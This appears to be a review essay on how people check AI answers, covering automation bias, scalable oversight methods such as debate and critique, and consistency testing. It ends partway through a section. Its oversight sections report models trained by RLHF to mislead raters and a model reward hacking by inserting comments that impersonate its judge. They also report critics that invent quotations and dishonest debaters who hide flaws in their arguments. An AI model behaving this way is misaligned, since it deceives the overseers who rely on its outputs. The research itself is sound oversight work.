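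Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

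### Why wrong answers look right

One reason is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a piece of information seen early on. Researchers measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimates influenced the experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 10/20 = 0.5, equal to the weight of the pathologist's own first estimate.

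A weight of about one half can be reasonable when advice is good and independent, and the experts did become more accurate overall. But about 7% of the time, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Anchoring can also affect how people choose between several AI answers. Xu's participants tended to favour the first of the model's two suggestions, even when the second was right.

People also accept wrong answers because the account of how the AI reached them sounds sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts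 were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

The next study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong outputs as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a text that cited its evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each percentage comes from only 23 judgements, and each type of summary was used for different tasks. Participants who accepted wrong outputs often wrote that the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

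Fluent wording may have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

Human checkers may miss an AI's error even when they see clear evidence of it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. The five programmers who produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise it had a similar problem.

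### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Researchers have found the same pattern in radiology and airport baggage screening, so it probably applies to checking AI answers too, although this experiment did not test that.

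Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem, because when errors are rare, people all tend to miss them. In the 10% condition, the majority verdict of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did, because the average student missed more than half of them.

Human review can catch fewer errors as models improve. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and a reviewer misses 35% of those errors. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer catches 13 errors and lets 7 through. A newer model gets only 4% wrong, but the reviewer misses 60% of those errors, catching 1.6 per 100 answers and letting 2.4 through. The newer model is still safer because fewer errors get through overall.

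### Answering first and looking for the flaw

The best-known remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises research on such interventions, reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three interventions designed to force more careful thought failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

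Rosbach's experts also made their own estimates first, and the AI still influenced them. But writing down an answer first makes any disagreement visible, which gives the checker something specific to investigate. Reading the task carefully before turning to the AI also seems to help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a model that gave plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it least made sure they understood the task, while those who relied on it most tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs. Some accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it.

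Another remedy is to look deliberately for what could be wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although they worked less well. Doing both was no better than identifying assumptions alone.

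Checkers can go further by naming in advance what would show the answer to be wrong. The best evidence for this comes from the programmers. One of them noticed that the supplied example never tested a requirement to ignore capital letters, and a test of that requirement failed, exposing the defect. The high success rate of such targeted tests is encouraging, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not randomly assign people to use them.

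### Planted errors and time limits

An organisation that reviews many answers can plant known errors among them and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Epping and colleagues tested a similar method with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Participants got feedback on the third of the images that had known labels. Among the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share of cancerous images among the known ones to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

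Frequent planted errors therefore work partly just by making reviewers quicker to object, which is worthwhile if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The experiment found a clearer improvement when some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and corrected the result using the known images. With 20% cancerous cells in both sets, this reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%.

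The evidence on feedback is more limited for AI answers. After three tasks, Dissanayake's participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but aimed it better. Practice may explain part of the gain.

A single reminder may not help for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to spread planted errors throughout the work instead of putting them all at the start.

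An organisation can also plant errors to measure how good a check is. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 probably catches between 40% and 80% of errors of that kind, and the organisation can use this range in the expected-loss rule. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real mistakes, and someone has to remove them before anyone uses the answers.

Time limits make checking worse. Under time pressure, the experts in Rosbach's study gave the AI's estimates more weight. They didn't switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth. Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without time pressure, and that paying people for right answers and giving them feedback did not remove the harm.

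A heavy workload has the same effect as a time limit. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that thorough review is possible only if

number of answers × time needed per answer ≤ reviewers' available time

A reviewer with six hours a day can spend ten minutes on each of 36 answers. If 72 arrive, the reviewer must either leave half unreviewed or spend only five minutes on each. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Reviewing 36 answers properly and marking the rest as unchecked is safer than skimming all 72.

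### Better displays

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of the outputs correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

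Participants did not catch more errors with the new display, but when they did find one, the average time fell from 271 to 230 seconds. When they accepted a wrong output, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The display put green ticks next to requirements that the agent had classed as met, even when they weren't, and this may have reassured people.

An AI's explanations help people judge its answers in some cases but not others. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those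 without AI. Those who saw a single diagnosis or a ranked list of five showed no clear gain.

Part of that advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. On cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage, although it still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The ranked list was the riskiest format, because when its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two formats.

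A display can help more if it adds information from outside the answer, unlike the green ticks, which relied only on the agent's own account of its work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested these cues together, so it can't show which ones helped.

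### A procedure for a human check

The steps below use the best-supported remedies. Their combined effect is unknown, and Ghosh's results show that adding steps doesn't always help.

1. Read the question and write down an answer before looking at the AI's. If that would take too long, write down a rough range or the points a good answer must cover.
2. Read the AI's answer and list the assumptions it depends on. Pick the one that would do the most harm if it were false.
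3. Write down what would show that assumption to be wrong, such as a charge and an equal refund that don't cancel out.
4. Run that test or open that source, and compare the result with what you wrote.
5. If your answer and the AI's differ, find evidence that settles the point. Don't simply prefer your own answer, especially outside your field.
6. Before accepting the answer, ask whether a wrong answer would have passed the same checks. If it would have, treat the answer as unchecked, however sure you feel.

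## Judging answers beyond the checker's own ability

A checker can write down an answer before reading the AI's and then compare the two, but this stops working once the model can solve problems that the checker can't. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise systems that outperform them. Most of this research aims to produce accurate ratings for training models, but someone deciding whether to accept a single answer has the same problem.

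### What changes when the model is better than the checker

A checker who can't re-solve the problem has to judge the model's argument instead, and errors in that argument get harder to see as models improve. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and a checker can recognise 60 of them. The developer trains the model on the checker's verdicts, which removes 90% of those 60 errors and none of the others. Of the 46 errors left, the checker can recognise only 6. The model now makes fewer than half as many errors, but the checker's false acceptance rate has risen from 40% to 87%.

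Training can also create new errors that look right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, developers train one model to predict people's ratings of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss a certain kind of mistake, the predicted ratings won't be lower for answers that contain it, so training won't discourage it. Training can even reinforce the mistake if it makes answers more convincing.

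*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models trained on human judgements. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

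People then judged the models' answers from before and after this training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
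| Reading, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a student's tests because their errors appeared only on inputs the student didn't try. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its errors were easier to spot.

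### What researchers have found since

Many papers cited this experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the question couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only raise its score by sounding convincing.

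They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The programming task had a milder form of the flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

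The original authors replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and said they had withheld the story from raters on purpose because real raters don't have time to read long documents. That is true of some rating work, but the 2024 paper didn't mention either choice. The human results still show how often people accept wrong answers from a model trained only to persuade, but they are weak evidence about what RLHF does when the model and the rater have the information they need.

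In the newer *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in a cleaner set-up, though with an AI judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

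### How experiments imitate a stronger model

To measure whether a judge is right, researchers have to use questions that somebody can already answer. They then put the judge at a disadvantage. Some experiments hide information from the judge, such as a passage that only the models can read. Others use a less able judge, such as a smaller model or a person with no training in the subject.

The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

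Hiding the passage from the judge or using a smaller model as the judge doesn't fully reproduce the real problem. When the passage is hidden, a debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence, which tells us little about whether the judge could follow a difficult argument. A smaller model has usually learned from similar text to the larger one, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between people and a superhuman system may produce different kinds of failure. They add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and a smaller judge is a fairly close match for that situation.

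The models in these experiments also have little incentive to deceive. Kenton and colleagues instructed some of their models to give wrong answers, but training for reward soon overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other. The models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

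In theory, the judge of a debate doesn't need to follow the whole argument. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one debater says it contains a mistake. That debater has to say which half the mistake is in, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to some software, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They trace the function until they disagree only about which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

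Following one path is necessary because the full argument may be too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can carry out a short computation even when a version that a person could check would be too long even for the AI to write.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not help people. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the passage. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

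Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. In their main design, a participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited about half of the participants from people who started with a false belief about the general topic.

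| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge of a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge of a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The debate clearly helped people more than the consultant did, but their judgments were still unreliable. The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. Guessing would get 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than that. Weighted votes by groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

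Discussion among the judges could also do harm. In groups of similar judges, the only judge with the right answer tended to give it up, and this happened more often than the only judge with a wrong answer switching to the right one. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

A judge who finds debates confusing may do better with a less hostile format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their differences step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of models.

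Debate has shown clearer benefits as a way to train models. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the first model's solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more important because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

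This worked only when the critic had a limit of 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the first model reply partly made up for this.

A person can stage a small debate with ordinary chatbots by asking for the case for each answer in a separate conversation, passing the arguments back and forth, and giving both sides the same short word limit. As with any disagreement between models, the most useful result is a disputed claim that the person can look up, which is much safer than choosing the side that argues better.

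### Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

The halving procedure assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

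For example, a computer can quickly show that a certain number with over 600 digits isn't prime, even though finding its factors may be beyond any known method. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime and split the claim into two parts: no factor lies below some number X, and none lies above it. Both debaters know that at least one part is false, but neither can tell which. If the honest debater challenges the wrong part, the dishonest one wins, and splitting the parts further doesn't help.

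In this example, a judge might notice that finding factors is harder than following the proof that they exist. Judges had no such clue in the physics arguments. To build an argument like those, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that sounds natural and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. After enough rounds, either the debater is defending something true or the argument rests on several substantial falsehoods. A judge who samples a few steps will usually find them sound, just as in an honest argument.

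In response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different debate format. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false part. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says 90% is too low. The part is probably true, but the estimate was off by only 10 points, so the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so hiding the flaw no longer benefits a prover who doesn't know where it is.

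The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts a little. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most studies show this. Overturning the claim would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with twenty steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 20% chance that the proof fails, so ρ is 20.

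An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, this is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/160,000 for a proof whose ρ is 20 in every round. Rewards this small would probably be hard to detect in training. The protocol errs toward rejecting arguments. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can still defeat unstable false arguments, but the protocol may also reject a correct proof that depends on every step.

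The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### Assisted critique

In assisted critique, a model points out a specific flaw in an answer and a person checks whether it is real. The person makes the final decision, whereas the reviewer models discussed earlier gave the verdict themselves. In theory, confirming a flaw can take much less skill than finding it. For example, someone who could not have spotted that a program fails on an empty list can still run the program on an empty list and see it fail.

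Early experiments supported this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps up as models improve depends on which effect grows faster.

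Elasky and colleagues tested when a critique helps a weaker judge, using models in place of people. A strong model solved programming or visual logic problems and argued for its answer. In one condition, a second copy of the model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments. The judge's score gave equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones.

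| Writer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

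*The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The checking rates come from a review of cases in which the judge's verdict was right.*

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairs also did less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to rely on. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just five pairs, and the three where the critic helped were also the most capable.

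Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. It therefore makes sense for someone checking one answer to ask for a single critique and use the remaining time to test it.

The main objection is that the critic also has to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on problems with known answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for being right, but it made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore find a real flaw and fail to convince the judge, and it can also persuade a careless judge of a flaw that doesn't exist.

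It's best to treat a critique like any other reviewer's objection and count it only if the person checking the answer can confirm it independently. This deals with false objections, but it doesn't help when the critic finds nothing, because the critic may also have missed a flaw.

### Decomposition

Decomposition means splitting a hard question into parts that a person can check separately. To judge a claim that a company can afford a loan, for example, a person might check the company's current income, its existing debts, the interest rate and the repayment amount. The checker also has to confirm that the parts together support the conclusion, because every part can be correct even if the argument leaves out a large tax bill.

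In theory, people can judge the small steps of an answer even when they can't judge the whole. Amplification, which Christiano and co-authors proposed in 2018, builds on this by combining answers to easier questions into an answer to a harder one. A model trained on the combined answers can then help with even harder questions.

Small error rates add up quickly, though. If a person makes twenty judgements, each right 98% of the time and independent of the others, the chance that all twenty are right is

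0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

To get all twenty right 95% of the time, the person would have to be right about 99.7% of the time on each.

If the checker rejects an argument whenever any step looks wrong, it will reject many sound arguments but pass few flawed ones. A sound argument with twenty steps passes 67% of the time, so about one in three sets off a false alarm. An argument with one bad step passes only if the checker misses that step and approves the other nineteen, which happens 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 1.4% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 49, and the checker can look again at any step it rejected.

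That result assumes the bad step is as easy to judge as the others. In one test by Wen and colleagues, readers accepted wrong answers 65% of the time. If the bad step is persuasive enough for the checker to accept it that often, the flawed argument passes 44% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Splitting an argument helps most when it makes the bad step easier to see.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

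Xu and colleagues tested decomposition on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into subtasks and answered them. People then gave their own answers to the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on expert-level questions and 10 points on factual questions that require searching. The test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so each of these gains comes from a handful of questions.

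It made no difference on any of the three deception-detection datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model split the conversations by topic, which revealed little about whether a speaker was deceptive. Deception can show in how statements fit together, so judging them one at a time may miss it.

Barnes and Christiano point out that obfuscated arguments limit decomposition as well as debate. If one step in 10,000 is false and nobody knows which, checking 100 random steps will find it 1% of the time. They propose trusting only arguments short enough that random checking would find a single flaw, or robust enough that the conclusion fails only if there are many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

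### Accepting a conclusion without following the whole argument

Zhang and colleagues worked out when local checks are enough to accept a claim. Their approach comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Their version allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes while checking. The person can certify a conclusion under these conditions:

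1. The claim is definitely true or false, and neither it nor the records behind it change during the review.
2. If the claim is false, each check has a known minimum chance of exposing this, whatever the model says.
3. The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
4. The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and can collect it in the time available.

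Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. Then

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

Multiplying these limits over all the checks gives the highest possible chance of accepting a false claim. The person accepts the claim once that product falls below a target such as 5%, and rejects it as soon as a check fails.

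One of their examples is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks randomly chosen ones against the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Even if every check is accurate, the organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and would show for certain whether the schedule has a conflict.

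Local checks work much better when a false claim is likely to fail each one, and some mathematical tests are designed this way. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so five tests done without error, each with a new random list, would let it through at most about 3% of the time.

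Zhang and colleagues compared five of these tests with redoing the whole multiplication, assuming that the person puts the same total effort into either method and gets the full multiplication right about 94% of the time and each small test right about 99% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong product was at most 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests, so only the tests met the 5% target. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product was slightly lower with the tests, 91% compared with 94%, because each extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. If the person does each of the five tests correctly only 95% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 77%.

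The person can also ask the model to explain things, but the explanations don't count as evidence. If the model's answers steer the person towards checking safe parts of the argument, passing those checks proves little. Zhang and colleagues solve this by keeping a fixed share of the checks random and counting only the protection that the random checks provide.

The guarantee is a theorem, but nobody has measured the checking probabilities for real people on these tasks. The paper's simulations used a second model in place of the person. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. For many answers, the second condition also cannot be met. If a model recommends a strategy for a company, no list of requirements covers everything that could be wrong with it, so nobody can say how often a bad strategy would pass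 a random check.

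## Testing a system when no answer key exists

The organiser in the last example could certify a conference schedule because every requirement was on a list. Forecasts, strategies and research proposals have no such list, and it may take years to find out whether one was right. A tester can still estimate how reliable the system that produced them is by comparing its answers across many questions.

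### Relations between answers

A consistency relation is a rule that correct answers to two or more linked questions must jointly obey. The probabilities of an event and of its negation must add up to 1. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. A chess position must keep its value if White and Black swap pieces and everything else stays the same. (Rewording a question tests the simplest relation, which is that the answer stays the same.)

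*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing systems that outperform people by checking whether their answers fit relations that must hold between correct answers. If a system's answers break one of these relations, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of the questions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how likely a planned rail line is to open by the end of 2030, and it answers 60%. In a new conversation, the user asks how likely the line is to be still unopened by then, and it answers 55%. Exactly one of these must happen, so the correct probabilities add up to 100%, but the answers add up to 115%. At least one is wrong, and the two errors must total at least 15 points. The sum doesn't show which answer is wrong:

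| Correct chance that the line opens | Error in the 60% | Error in the 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 15 points too high |
| 45% | 15 points too high | None |
| 20% | 40 points too high | 25 points too low |

Waiting until 2030 won't settle it either, because both outcomes are possible in every row.

Someone who treated these percentages as fair prices for bets that each pay $1 would spend $1.15 on the pair and get exactly $1 back. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability if and only if nobody can build a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that this is useful for testing AI because a program can search for a Dutch book without knowing how any event turned out.

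### Chess, forecasts and legal judgements

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Swapping the two sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. The program did worse on 200,000 random positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of these and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

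Searching eight times as many possible continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

The forecasting test used questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Each violation got a score from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share that scored above 0.2.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
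|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 31% | 13% |
| A quantity such as a world record moves only one way over time | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Asking exactly the same question four times suggested that chance variation explained less than a fifth of the large rewording violations.

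For the legal test, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but then granted it when the suspect's record was made worse. They also tested a small model trained to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

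Newer models have improved on some relations more than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that, when asked in English, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But on questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as a condition gets stronger, their answers moved the wrong way about 30% of the time.

Results also depend on whether the tester asks linked questions together or separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave three models 30 sets of linked forecasting questions. When each question had its own conversation, most models broke most of the relations more than half the time. When all the linked questions were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 10% of the sets and Gemma-4-31B on one. A model that has already written 60% can subtract it from 100% to answer the opposite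 question. A tester looking for errors should therefore ask the questions in separate conversations. Asking them together is better for a user who needs a usable set of probabilities.

The tester also has to check that the relation holds. If one rail question means "open to passengers" and the other means "construction finished", both answers could be correct.

### Consistent and still wrong

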